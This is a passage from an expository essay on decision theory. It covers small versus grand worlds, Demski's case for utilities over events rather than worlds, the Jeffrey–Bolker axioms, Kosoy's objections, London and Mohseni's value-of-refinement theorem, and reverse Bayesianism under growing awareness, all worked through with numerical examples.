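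Shafer concludes that an expected-utility analysis is only an argument by analogy. It compares the agent's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and in some cases other arguments are more convincing. The comparison suits numbered tickets in a drum, where Savage's condition holds. It suits Jones's ticket on his own holiday less well, because the event that decides whether he wins the car also affects how much he wants it.

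Joyce replied in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, the 1999 book that contains the chapter *Decision Problems*. In his view, an agent can justifiably act on a small-world analysis, without carrying out a larger one, if she expects that the larger one would lead to the same choice. Jones can buy the convertible without working through inflation and family illness if he believes that it would still be the best choice once he included them.

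This is a weaker requirement on the small world than Savage's condition, because only the choice has to stay the same under a fuller analysis. If such an analysis lowered the convertible from 2.5 to 2 and left the sedan at 1.8, Jones would still have bought the right car, even though his number for the convertible was wrong. The reply also explains when an agent should think further before choosing. If Jones suspects that his holiday depends on a decision his employer will announce tomorrow, he has no reason to expect today's ranking to last, and he should wait if he would lose little by waiting.

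The reply does not fully answer Shafer, because it depends on the larger analysis having a result for Jones to predict. If he would construct new values while doing that analysis, he would have to predict what he would come to want. People can sometimes do this, as when someone knows that she always regrets buying clothes in a hurry. But predicting her later values does not show that they are more correct than her earlier ones, or that she held them all along.

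### Whether there must be a largest world

A larger analysis can itself be overturned by a still larger one. Jones's value of 3 for the convertible with a holiday covers holidays with good and bad weather, and journeys with and without a breakdown. If only an analysis that included everything could justify his purchase, he would need at least some idea of what that analysis would contain.

Savage considered using the entire history of the universe, past, present and future, as the single world for every decision. He saw no harm in principle in choosing the larger of two worlds, but he found this one vague and suspected that nobody could make it precise without leaving something out. He therefore used this grand world to explain what small worlds leave out, and did not expect anyone to write it down.

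Agents may not need a finest level of states to calculate expected utilities. Joyce says that Savage's formula is sure to be right only for grand-world decisions, where the state and the act together settle everything the agent cares about. People never face such decisions, so he thinks that any acceptable theory must be partition invariant, as Jeffrey's is. In a later chapter of his book, *Evidential Decision Theory*, Joyce credits Jeffrey's theory with "a neat solution to the problem of small worlds". Agents can then average utilities over finer and finer states without ever reaching a last level, and some theories have no finest states at all.

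But such a theory only keeps the agent's values consistent across the distinctions she has drawn, and it cannot reveal one she has missed. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) defines a small world as a situation whose structure the agent fully knows, and a large world as one where she does not know or anticipate everything that might be relevant. Savage's grand world differs from a large world in this sense, because its states already have probabilities and its consequences already have values.

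In a large world, Joyce's test becomes harder to apply. Jones can ask whether inflation would change his mind, but he cannot ask the same about a factor he has never thought of. He can only consider how similar choices have turned out. If he still endorsed most of his past purchases after learning more, he has some reason to trust this one. The kidney patient has less reason to trust overall success rates because he has seen one reverse. Choosing a small world is therefore a matter of experience, as Savage thought, and an agent with little experience of a kind of decision has little basis for choosing one.

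If there is no largest world, nobody has ever assigned a utility to a complete state, only to descriptions that could be divided into finer ones. This is awkward for the view that utilities attach primarily to fully specified states. But the inheritance rule still fails, because the convertible was worth 2 to Jones only while a holiday was as likely as not. His value of 3 for the convertible with a holiday is also provisional, and would fall if he learned that it rains all summer where he plans to go.

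## A button to be pushed some day: preferences over events without worlds

Savage built his theory on complete states of the world, though he doubted that anyone could describe one. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that decision theory can do without such states by attaching utilities to events instead. An event is anything that might turn out to be the case, and it can be as coarse as "someone pushes the button some day". This argument is the strongest case for treating type-level preferences as primitive, meaning that the agent need not derive them from preferences about anything finer.

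### Utility as a function of complete worlds

Demski rejects a view he calls "reductive utility", in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, down to the position of every particle. An agent's beliefs are probabilities over such worlds, and a utility function gives each world a number. The function must also be computable, so a program given the description of a world could calculate its utility to any desired accuracy. Demski has not seen anyone defend the whole view in print, but he thinks that many people assume much of it. The view is attractive because, if everything is physical, the physical facts should settle how good a world is, and because an agent who reasons with her utilities presumably has some way of calculating them.

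The view requires a complicated utility function. If someone cares about beauty and a world is a list of particles, her utility function has to identify the beautiful things from that list. The forager's utility function would have to identify mushrooms and stomach aches from a similar list.

But people had preferences about food and company long before anyone had heard of atoms, and physicists may yet replace quarks with something else. If utilities belonged to configurations of particles, each such discovery would remove the things the agent had assigned utilities to. Ben Pace, who held the reductive view until he read Demski's essay, writes in a review that he might have woken up in a world of wands and spells, and thinks he could still have acted in it. Demski therefore starts from what the agent can think about, without denying that tables consist of quarks. The agent infers both tables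 and quarks from her experience and can have preferences about either.

There may also be no finest description of the world, as Savage's trouble with the grand world suggested. This argument is weaker than the first, because the universe could be definite even if nobody finishes describing it. In another essay, *probability is real and value is complex*, Demski says that people can compare events fairly easily but can hardly compare entire worlds.

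### The button

Demski's remaining argument concerns goals that no program can evaluate world by world. Suppose an agent faces an endless series of rounds and can push a button in any of them. A history has utility 1 if she pushes the button at least once and 0 if she never does. (Demski uses 10 and −10.) Someone who wants mathematicians to prove a certain conjecture some day, no matter when, has a preference of the same form.

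We can write a history as an endless string of digits, with 1 for a round in which she pushes the button and 0 for any other round. A program can read the string from the left and report a utility of 1 when it finds a 1. But if it stops and reports 0 after, say, a million zeros, it will wrongly report 0 for a history whose only push comes in round 1,000,001. If it keeps reading until it finds a 1, it will never report a utility for a history with no pushes. So no program computes this utility function.

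Computable utilities must be continuous, meaning that rounds far enough in the future make almost no difference. If a first push in round n were worth 2 to the power −n, a program could read ten empty rounds and output 0 with an error below 0.0005. But an agent with those utilities wants the button pushed early, which is different from wanting it pushed some day.

Now let the agent assign probabilities to events instead. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she will never push the button, and a chance of 0.8 × 2⁻ⁿ that she will first push it in round n. The chances for the first three rounds are therefore 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and all the rounds together have 0.8. After k empty rounds, the expected utility of her situation is

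0.8 × 2⁻ᵏ ÷ (0.8 × 2⁻ᵏ + 0.2) = 4 ÷ (4 + 2ᵏ)

| Empty rounds so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.004 |

These figures satisfy the averaging equation at every step. At the start, she has a 0.4 chance of a push in the first round, worth 1, and a 0.6 chance of an empty round, after which her situation is worth 0.67. The average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.8. She can keep updating this way forever without examining an infinite history. If she can push the button now, she should, since that guarantees a utility of 1. Demski says the example only shows how an agent can update such a preference, and does not solve the procrastination puzzles he took it from.

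One reader of the essay suggested describing the worlds differently. If there are just two worlds, one with a push and one without, their utilities are trivial to compute. But the agent observes single rounds, so her description has to include the rounds. Suppose we put an extra digit at the front of each string, 1 if she ever pushes the button and 0 if she does not. A program can then compute the utility of a world by reading only that digit, but it can't always recognise which strings are worlds. The string that starts with 1 and continues with zeros forever describes no possible history, and no program could discover this by reading finitely many digits.

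The example refutes only the requirement that utility be computable. Someone could accept that her utility function on worlds exists but that no program can compute it. Demski later acknowledged that he had combined separate points and set up a "false dichotomy for illustration". His more modest claim is that an uncomputable utility function looks strange if utility is basically a function of worlds, but natural if the agent has only expectations about events.

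### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Demski turns to Jeffrey for a theory of preferences over events. We have used Jeffrey's averaging equation since the forager example. The mathematician Ethan Bolker gave the theory its axioms, and Bolker (1967) states a theorem on when numerical probabilities and utilities can represent an agent's preferences. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains the theory for economists.

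Savage assigns probabilities to states and utilities to consequences, whereas Jeffrey assigns both to the same propositions and calls a proposition's utility its desirability. The agent's propositions form an algebra, which means that if A and B belong to it, so do "not A" and "A or B". She ranks all of them except the contradiction, which cannot be true.

Bolker also assumes that the algebra has no smallest elements, or "atoms", so any proposition that could be true divides into two more specific ones that could each be true. Broome illustrates this with one of Savage's own examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer may or may not get cramp, and if she does, she may or may not drown. Suppose a swim without cramp is worth 10, cramp without drowning 5 and drowning −495, and one cramp in a hundred is fatal. Then cramp is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × (−495) = 0. If one swim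 in twenty leads to cramp, a swim is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5. A lifeguard who prevented every drowning would raise the value of cramp to 5 and of a swim to 9.75. Each of these outcomes can be divided again, and no outcome has a utility independent of the agent's beliefs. The button example satisfies Bolker's assumption only if its events can be divided too, for instance by whether it is raining when she pushes.

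Broome treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so one can accept the theory and still keep worlds. But the algebra contains no proposition true in exactly one world. Demski leaves worlds out entirely, which the axioms allow. He also doubts that Jeffrey was committed to assuming that every proposition can be divided.

The axioms require the agent's ranking to be complete and, in a technical sense, continuous. Two more do most of the work:

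- Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies between them in her ranking. If she likes them equally, "A or B" is equally good.
- Impartiality: take two equally good propositions that exclude each other, and combine each with a third that excludes both and is better or worse than they are. The two combinations are equally good only if the original propositions are equally probable, and the result of this test must not depend on the third proposition.

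The button example illustrates the impartiality test. "First push in round 1" and "first push in round 2" both have utility 1, and "no push ever" has utility 0. The utility of "round 1 or never" is 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 0.67, and the utility of "round 2 or never" is 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. The agent prefers the first combination, so she must think a first push in round 1 is more likely. "First push after round 2" also has a probability of 0.2, and combining it with "never" gives 0.5 again. An observer could therefore infer from her preferences that she considers a first push in round 2 as likely as a later one.

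Unlike Jones in Savage's theory, an agent in Jeffrey's theory never has to consider a gamble she believes impossible. Broome's example is a gamble that produces fine weather if a coin lands heads, although no coin controls the weather. Jeffrey's theory keeps the probabilities the agent actually gives to propositions, and Jeffrey considered this its main advantage.

In return, an observer can learn less about the agent's beliefs from its preferences. Suppose the observer mistakenly thinks that the agent gives "never" a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and that it gives every round a probability a quarter lower than it really does, which keeps the total at 1. "Round 1 or never" now comes out at 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 and "round 2 or never" at 0.15 ÷ 0.55 = 0.27. These and all other propositions about the button keep their order, so no preference among them would reveal the mistake. Demski describes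 the general form of this ambiguity as a rotation that mixes probability with utility. As with Jones, the remedy is evidence about beliefs that does not come from preferences.

The kidney patient example raised another worry, Pearl's objection that Jeffrey's theory confuses choosing an act with learning that someone has chosen it. Broome thinks such objections may succeed against the theory as a guide to decisions, but not as a theory of how good things are. Joyce (1999) takes a similar view and proves a theorem like Bolker's that both causal and evidential decision theorists can use. In his view, the two camps share one account of value and disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Someone who agrees with Pearl about treatments can therefore still assign utilities to coarse propositions.

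### Primitive does not mean fixed

Even if type-level preferences are primitive, the theory does not guarantee that an agent will keep them when she learns more. For example, the proposition "no push in the first round" has a utility of 0.67 at the start, 0.5 after she has seen the second round pass without a push, and 0.33 after the third. She still wants exactly what she wanted before, but the probabilities of the different ways the proposition could be true have changed.

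The utility of a proposition generally depends on the relative probabilities of the different ways it can be true. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that a complete world is an exception, because it can be true in only one way. In a theory without complete worlds, a proposition's utility is not guaranteed to be fixed, however specific the proposition is.

Some coarse utilities are nevertheless stable. "She pushes the button some day" has utility 1 in every round. The agent does not care when she pushes it, so all its finer states have utility 1, and changing their proportions cannot change the average. The chess player's preference for winning was stable for the same reason. But this utility could become unstable if the agent drew a new distinction that mattered to her, such as whether a push in a given round would injure someone.

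A preference is primitive if the agent does not derive it from a finer one, and fixed if it stays the same when her beliefs change. Jeffrey's theory lets coarse preferences be primitive, but it does not support the inheritance rule's treatment of them as fixed. Even if the forager's utility for brown mushrooms is primitive, she must lower it from 10 to 2 when the harmful species spreads.

Treating an event's utility as primitive still makes a difference when the forager's judgements conflict. Suppose she is confident that a brown mushroom is worth 10 when the good species outnumbers the harmful one nine to one. Asked about each species, she guesses 12 for the good one and −12 for the harmful one, which gives a weighted average of 9.6. If utilities belonged first to the finer states, she would have to change the 10 to 9.6. On Demski's view, she must still satisfy the averaging equation, but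 she can choose which number to change. If she trusts her long experience of eating mushrooms more than her guess about an illness, she can keep the 10 and change the −12 to −8.

Some changes in utility are only changes of scale. Jeffrey also proposed giving utility 0 to whatever is certain, so that a proposition's utility measures how good the news of it would be. On that scale, learning that the push will come some day is worth 0.2 at the start, when the agent's situation is worth 0.8. The same news is worth 0.67 after three empty rounds, and 0 once she has seen the push, because it is no longer news. *Desire Expectation Invariance* calls it implausible to assume that a proposition's desirability doesn't depend on its probability or truth. Schwarz, answering a similar argument by Orri Stefansson, compares the disagreement to one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The gap between "some day"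 and "never" is 1 on either scale in every round. The forager's fall from 10 to 2 is more than a change of scale, because it puts mushrooms below bread.

### Getting the worlds back

Even if an agent begins with events, a standard theorem can turn her utilities into a function on worlds. Multiply the utility of each event by its probability. "Round 1 or never" has a probability of 0.6 and a utility of 0.67, so the product is 0.4. Utilities average when we combine events that exclude each other, but these products simply add:

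P(A or B) × U(A or B) = P(A) × U(A) + P(B) × U(B)

Bolker calls the product "value" in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*. Suppose that events are sets of points, and that probability and value are both countably additive, meaning that they add up over infinite as well as finite lists of mutually exclusive events. An event with probability 0 also has value 0. The Radon–Nikodym theorem then gives a function u on the points such that the utility of any event is the probability-weighted average of u over its points. In the button example, the points are histories, and u is the utility function on worlds that Demski wanted to do without. It is 1 for each history with a push and 0 for the empty one.

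The theorem shows that the agent's preferences can be described in terms of worlds, but not that they came from such a description. Here we calculated u from the utilities of events, but as with the forager's species, the direction of a calculation does not show which attitude came first. And no program can compute the u for the button, so the agent could not have used it to reach her utilities.

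The theorem also leaves u undetermined wherever the probability is zero. If every event can be divided further without end, each single world has probability zero. Changing one world's utility from 1 to −1,000 would then change no average and no preference. So the theorem does not determine how much the agent values any particular world. It fixes utilities only for collections of worlds with positive probability, which are events.

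Someone who wants to avoid worlds altogether could reject countable additivity. Bolker's continuity condition implies it, but an agent who can examine only finitely many of her beliefs could never check that she satisfies that condition. Suppose she gives probability 0.8 to the button being pushed some day, but her probabilities for the separate rounds add up to only 0.5, leaving 0.3 that isn't assigned to any particular round. No finite set of bets would expose an inconsistency, because the total for any finite number of rounds is below 0.8. Adding up the individual histories would value her situation at 0.5, but she values it at 0.8, so the worlds no longer determine the utilities of events.

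This way out lets her wait forever while remaining fairly sure that she will push the button some day. If the 0.5 is spread over the rounds in the same halving pattern as before, her confidence that she will push it never falls below 0.6, however many empty rounds she sees. Demski accepts that such a belief can be coherent, but he adds that people might strongly object if a system they had built behaved like this, and he leaves open how they could correct it. I find it hard to see this way out as an improvement on admitting worlds as a mathematical convenience, and the case for primitive preferences does not need it.

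### Kosoy's alternative

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the theory of agents, agrees with Demski that an agent should not need fundamental physics to have preferences. She thinks the agent can still have a utility function, as long as it applies to the world described in terms the agent already uses. The agent then uses finer physics only to predict how that world changes. For example, a gardener who wants ripe tomatoes can learn chemistry without asking how much she values nitrogen. Her utilities still depend on whether the tomatoes ripen, and the chemistry helps her predict which fertiliser will ripen them.

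Kosoy's approach attaches utility to a coarse description, and every finer state inherits that utility. This suits the gardener and the chess player, who have already found the description they care about. It would mislead the forager if her utility function applied to "I eat a brown mushroom", but it works for her if the function applies to a good supper and an untroubled night, and the species only help to predict them. So an agent needs to know which of her coarse preferences are final before she can use the approach. It also doesn't help her when a final preference turns out to cover two things, as winning did for the chess player whose opponents had let her win.

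Demski replied that people's utilities do not belong to any single coarse description. He imagined someone who thinks partly like an economist, for whom only individuals' pleasures count, and partly like a hippie, for whom people and places have good or bad energy. To reconcile the two, she would have to do some philosophy, and she might never finish. Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that a theory of ideal agents need not explain how people reconcile such outlooks. Her answer defends the theory, but it does not help someone who holds both outlooks reconcile them.

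In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy also doubts that events make the button's value computable. She changes the probabilities by supposing that someone writes a random program before the first round, tossing a coin for each digit, and that a machine pushes the button in round n if the program halts after n steps. The chance of a push within the first ten rounds is computable, because a program can read only a limited number of digits in ten steps, and one can try every possibility. But the chance of a push some day is the chance that a random program ever halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Running the programs for longer gives a better lower bound but never shows how far that bound is from the true value.

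An agent with these beliefs can therefore predict any finite number of rounds without being able to calculate the value of her situation. The earlier probabilities made that calculation easy because the chances after each round followed a simple formula. Kosoy's example shows that Demski's move to events makes such preferences manageable only for some beliefs, although the utility function on worlds is still uncomputable.

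Demski hopes to handle the harder cases with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may revise her expectations freely as long as nobody can too easily find a set of bets on which she is sure to lose. She could then value her situation at 0.6 today and correct the figure as more programs halt, much as people revise their confidence in unproved conjectures. But her figure would no longer be the exact average that her other beliefs imply, and Kosoy remains unconvinced that the method solves the problem.

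She questions whether agents need such preferences, because some of them leave an agent with no best plan. Suppose that a first push in round n is worth 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and never pushing is worth 0. Pushing one round later is always better, but never pushing is worst. Demski would have the agent accept a small loss, such as by pushing in round 10, which is worth about 0.999 and gives up less than a thousandth. Demski wants a theory that allows as many coherent preferences as possible, so that it does not rule out some that people really have.

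Kosoy's most serious complaint is that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory does not specify where an agent's propositions come from or how she should value new ones. Before her discovery, the forager had no proposition about the harmful species. Once she adds it, her old utility of 10 is not enough to determine what each species is worth. If she has never been ill from a mushroom and has no idea how she would feel about it, the theory provides no other way to work out those values.

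## Dividing an orange: valuing a distinction one had not drawn

Kosoy complained that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory gives an agent no way to value a proposition she has just thought of. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) extend that theory to the earlier question of whether it is worth looking for new distinctions before one knows what they will be. They prove that under certain conditions it always is.

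In the example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange in the wild and both claim it. They can divide it, or fight over it and risk getting nothing. Either way, one person's gain looks like the other's loss. When they talk, they learn that the arborist wants the seeds to grow more trees and the baker wants the rind for pastries. The option "divide the orange" had covered many different divisions, and one of them, with the seeds going to the arborist and the rind to the baker, gives both people what they want.

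### Splitting an act in two

London and Mohseni describe a decision by a list of mutually exclusive acts. Each act has a utility and a probability, since Jeffrey's theory treats acts as propositions. A refinement replaces one act with two more specific ones that the agent had not considered, and leaves the other acts unchanged. For example, the arborist might replace "divide the orange" with "divide it so that I get the seeds" and "divide it so that I get the rind". Splitting an act into five takes four refinements, so it is enough to study splits into two. The method also covers entirely new acts if the list includes an entry for acts the agent has not thought of yet, because she can then split that entry.

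Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 10. She doesn't know what distinction she will draw, but she thinks it equally likely that she will find variants worth 16 and 8, or variants worth 10 and 6. In each case she would think the two variants equally probable, so dividing the orange would be worth 12 on average in the first case and 8 in the second. Today she expects 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10, which is the value she already gives it.

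London and Mohseni require this match between present and expected value, and call it the Refinement Reflection Principle. If u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the variants will turn out to have, and q is the probability she will then give the first variant if she divides the orange, the principle is

U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂],

where U(A) is the act's present utility and E is her present expectation. If she expected further thought to raise the value to 11 on average, she would already have a reason to value the act at 11.

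The reflection principle restricts what the arborist may expect beforehand, but it lets the value change afterwards. She is certain that the value will not stay at 10, because it will be either 12 or 8. The averaging equation, by contrast, relates coarse and fine utilities that an agent has at the same time, and she satisfies it both before and after she refines. The inheritance rule would give both variants a utility of 10, which is consistent with the reflection principle but means that refinement can never teach her anything about value.

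### Why refinement pays

Suppose an act worth 10 splits into equally likely variants worth 14 and 6. The average is still 10, but the agent can now choose the variant worth 14 and gain 4.

London and Mohseni's theorem applies to agents who do not know these numbers in advance. Suppose the agent refines the best act on her list, satisfies the reflection principle, and thinks there is some chance that the variants will differ in value. Suppose also that she gives each variant a nonzero probability and that refining does not itself reduce her utility. Then she expects her best option after refinement to be strictly better than her best option now.

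The proof is short. For any q between 0 and 1,

max(u₁, u₂) ≥ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂,

and the two sides are equal only if u₁ = u₂. Now take the expectation of each side. By the reflection principle, the right side becomes the present value of the act. The left side is larger, because the variants may differ. In the earlier example, the arborist would choose a variant worth 16 in one case and 10 in the other, so she expects 13 instead of 10. If both variants disappoint her, she can also fall back on another act.

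The theorem requires her to refine her best act because refining a worse one may gain her nothing. If she already has an option worth 10, splitting another option worth 4 into variants worth 5 and 3 doesn't help her.

Reflection also takes time and effort. London and Mohseni consider an agent for whom this effort counts as the same loss at every refinement, and whose expected gains shrink towards zero. She should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. If the expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and the loss is 1.5 per step, she should refine twice, for an expected net gain of 3. If the loss is 5 per step, she should not start. This rule can stop her too early if the gains do not shrink steadily, for instance if she has to draw a distinction of little value before she can see a valuable one.

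### Bargaining over seeds and rind

London and Mohseni use John Nash's bargaining solution to work out what the arborist and the baker would agree on. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Suppose the whole orange is worth 1 to each of them and no agreement is worth 0. If the arborist gets a share x, the product is x × (1 − x), which is largest when x is one half, so each of them gets 0.5.

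After the refinement, they can bargain over the seeds and the rind separately. If the arborist cares only about seeds and the baker only about rind, she takes all the seeds, the baker takes all the rind, and each gets a payoff of 1, twice what each got before.

The gain is smaller when their interests overlap. If the arborist puts 75 per cent of the orange's value on the seeds and 25 per cent on the rind, and the baker does the reverse, the same division gives each 0.75. If they value the parts in the same proportions, each stays at 0.5. London and Mohseni conclude that both parties should expect to gain as long as there is some chance that their proportions differ.

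Their proof relies on the claim that adding feasible outcomes never lowers either party's payoff under Nash's solution. This is not true in general. Suppose two people can reach payoffs of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) and any mixture of these. Nash's solution gives each of them 0.75. If they discover another outcome worth 1 to the first person and 0.7 to the second, the solution moves there, because 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75, and the second person loses 0.05. The doubling result for the orange still holds, because we can calculate it directly.

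London and Mohseni also prove that if one player refines an act in a two-player game where each player's gain is the other's loss, the players' expected total payoff in the best equilibrium rises above zero. (In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.) The total rises because the players drop a variant when both prefer the alternative. The result does not apply to chess or poker, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed whatever distinctions they draw. It also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs, so it does not cover a baker who lies about wanting the rind.

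Refinement can also settle a conflict within one person. Suppose a woman cares about honesty and compassion but cannot say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Telling a friend an unwelcome truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for compassion, while keeping quiet scores 3 and 7. She then distinguishes telling him in private, which scores 9 and 8, from telling him in front of others, which scores 7 and −2. If she had thought these equally likely, her original scores were the correct averages. Telling him in private is better than keeping quiet on both counts, so she can choose it without weighing honesty against compassion. London and Mohseni show only that refinement may reveal such an option, and sometimes the dilemma will remain.

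### Distinctions that offer no choice

The theorem assumes that the agent can choose between the variants she discovers. London and Mohseni note that an agent may be able to distinguish states more finely than she can control them through her acts. This matters here because a finer model of the world often splits a state into variants that nobody can choose between. The kidney patient, for example, could not choose the size of her stone.

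With the original nine-to-one mix, the forager's evenings would be worth 12 if she could choose the good species whenever she liked, 11.4 if she could recognise the species but had to take what she found, and 10 if she could not tell them apart. The theorem covers only the first case. The second falls under an older theorem by I. J. Good (1967), which London and Mohseni take as their model. Under Good's theorem, free information about the world cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, provided, among other things, that her acts do not affect the states.

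An agent who can neither choose nor recognise the variants may still gain if the discovery changes the average enough to make her switch to another act. Suppose the forager expects that learning more about the wood will change her value for mushrooms from 10 to either 16 or 4, with equal probability. If it falls to 4, she will eat bread instead, which is worth 6, so her expected value rises from 10 to 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 6 = 11.

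The probability q raises a further problem, because in Jeffrey's theory the value of a coarse act depends on how the agent thinks she would carry it out. Suppose getting the seeds is worth 14 to the arborist and getting the rind is worth 6. Once she has drawn the distinction and can choose, she will take the seeds, so "divide the orange" is worth 14 to her, not 10. If she foresees this, the reflection principle seems to require her to value the act at 14 already, in which case refining would gain her nothing.

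To avoid this, q has to be the probability that she would end up with each variant if she divided the orange without making the distinction. The theorem then compares choosing with the distinction to choosing without it, which is fair if she must otherwise act at once. But an agent who knows she will have time to think before cutting the orange can already expect more than the average utility under q, just as Savage's Jones could value a convertible partly for the chance to sell it later.

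It is also debatable whether the arborist has learned anything about her values. She presumably wanted seeds before she met the baker, and had not noticed that the two of them could divide the orange by its parts. She derived her preference for sharing from her wish for seeds, so she can recompute it once she notices this. London and Mohseni say they model agents who specify more precisely what they already care about, and they set aside experiences that transform what someone wants.

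If the arborist had no attitude to seeds or rind until she drew the distinction, the gain from 10 to 14 would be harder to interpret. She would have reached the 10 using her old values and the 14 using her new ones. She could count the difference as an improvement only if she accepted beforehand that her new values would be better guides than her old ones, which the reflection principle assumes she does.

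### Keeping the old proportions

London and Mohseni's work belongs to a wider literature on awareness growth. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. She may be unaware of it because she lacks the concept or because the possibility has slipped her mind. Her awareness can grow by refinement or by expansion, which adds a possibility she had left out altogether.

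The best-known rule for such cases is reverse Bayesianism, which Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive from assumptions about choice. An agent who adds new possibilities keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones, just as an agent who rules out possibilities in ordinary Bayesian updating keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. One of their examples is Columbus, who could not have included a new continent among the possible results of his voyage. Suppose he gave reaching India a probability of 0.6, turning back 0.3 and sinking 0.1. If he learned that an unknown continent might be in the way and gave that a probability of 0.5, the others would fall to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, keeping their ratio of 6 to 3 to 1.

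Karni and Vierø also assume that new awareness never changes how an agent ranks gambles over consequences she already knew, so the utilities of those consequences stay fixed. This works well for discoveries about what causes what. In another of their examples, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. Once doctors understood this, they had good reason to remove the bowls, without changing their minds about how bad ants or fever were. But the theory doesn't let a known consequence divide, so if "eating a brown mushroom" is a consequence with utility 10, its utility stays at 10.

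Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) applies the same principle to both refinement and expansion. According to London and Mohseni, his account of refinement resembles theirs but deals with uncertainty about probabilities rather than utilities. They relax his rule so that when the arborist looks more closely at an act, she may decide that she is more or less likely to perform it than she had thought.

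Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) object in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that reverse Bayesianism does not fully determine the new probabilities. Columbus, for example, could not use it to decide whether to give the continent a probability of 0.5 or 0.05. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism also does not determine an agent's starting probabilities. This seems a fair defence of the theory, though it leaves the new probabilities undetermined.

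A more serious objection is that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson describe someone deciding whether to go to the beach. She gives sun a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4, and some kind of weather she hasn't thought of 0.2. She expects that once she has thought of it, she will give either sun 0.6 and cloud 0.2 or sun 0.2 and cloud 0.6, with equal probability. Her expected probability for each is still 0.4, so her present beliefs are a sensible average of her possible future ones. Yet she is certain to break the reverse rule, because she will no longer consider sun and cloud equally likely. Steele and Stefánsson would keep the old proportions only when the new possibility is not evidence about the old ones.

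Discoveries also tend to bring ordinary information. If the forager hears of the harmful species because a neighbour has fallen ill, she learns both that the species exists and that someone nearby has been eating it. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) separates the two effects, and reverse Bayesianism is the special case in which the discovery brings no ordinary information. In Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø's (2020) generalisation of the original theory, a discovery can rule out states that the agent had thought possible.

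*Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) argues that an agent must settle how her set of possibilities has changed before a rule such as reverse Bayesianism can extend her beliefs to the new set. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent who is even slightly unsure of her original probabilities may not appear to follow the rule, because a discovery can lead her to abandon those probabilities for another set she had in reserve.

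### Expecting one's ranking to stay the same

Steele and Stefánsson's own proposal is that an agent's present probability for an event should equal the probability she expects to give it after her awareness grows. They defend this with a betting argument. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that greater awareness will lead her to give sun a probability of 0.4, but her present probability for sun, conditional on that happening, is 0.6. A bookmaker sells her a one-dollar bet on sun for 60 cents, refundable if her probability does not become 0.4, and offers to buy it back for 40 cents if it does. He also sells her, for 10 cents, a side bet that pays 20 cents if her probability becomes 0.4. She considers each trade fair when she makes it, yet she loses 10 cents whatever happens.

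They extend the idea to preferences. If an agent predicts that nothing will happen to her except that she becomes more aware, she should not predict that her ranking of two acts will change. By "predict" they mean that she compares the utilities she expects the acts to have for her later, so she can still think a change of ranking very likely. Suppose the forager values mushrooms at 10 and bread at 9. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that learning more will lower the value of mushrooms to 8.5 and a 10 per cent chance that it will raise it to 23.5. The average is 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 23.5 = 10, so she obeys the principle, even though she will probably end up preferring bread.

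No betting argument of the same kind supports the principle for preferences, so Steele and Stefánsson argue from the consequences of breaking it. Suppose someone prefers the beach to staying at home, but predicts that she will prefer home once she can name the weather she hasn't thought of. She should then be willing to pay now to stop herself from staying at home later, which seems irrational because she would be paying to act on less information. The forager has no such reason to commit herself to mushrooms. If she waits and then chooses, she expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 23.5 = 10.45, which is better than 10.

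Paying to restrict one's later choices can be rational. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, a father of toddlers has a vasectomy because he expects to be tempted by another child later, when he will remember the sleepless nights less vividly. Brian Hedden (2015) objects to more general reflection principles because people's preferences often depend on what they have already chosen, so such a principle could make someone's present preference depend on which choice she expects to make. Steele and Stefánsson reply that their version does not apply if she makes a choice in the meantime, since more than her awareness has then changed. They also exclude experiences that change a person's fundamental values.

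These exclusions protect the principle, but they also mean that it gives little guidance when a final preference turns out to cover two things. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic ends as given. The chess player who discovers that opponents have let her win could apply the principle only if she already had some expectation of how she would come to value such wins.

Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, give an example where the agent has no such expectation. A woman who has never heard of turmeric prefers fish to soup. She then eats a delicious soup, asks what is in it and learns about turmeric. Now she prefers soup with turmeric to any fish. In their view, her preferences have changed at the most basic level, because she could not have wanted something she had no idea of.

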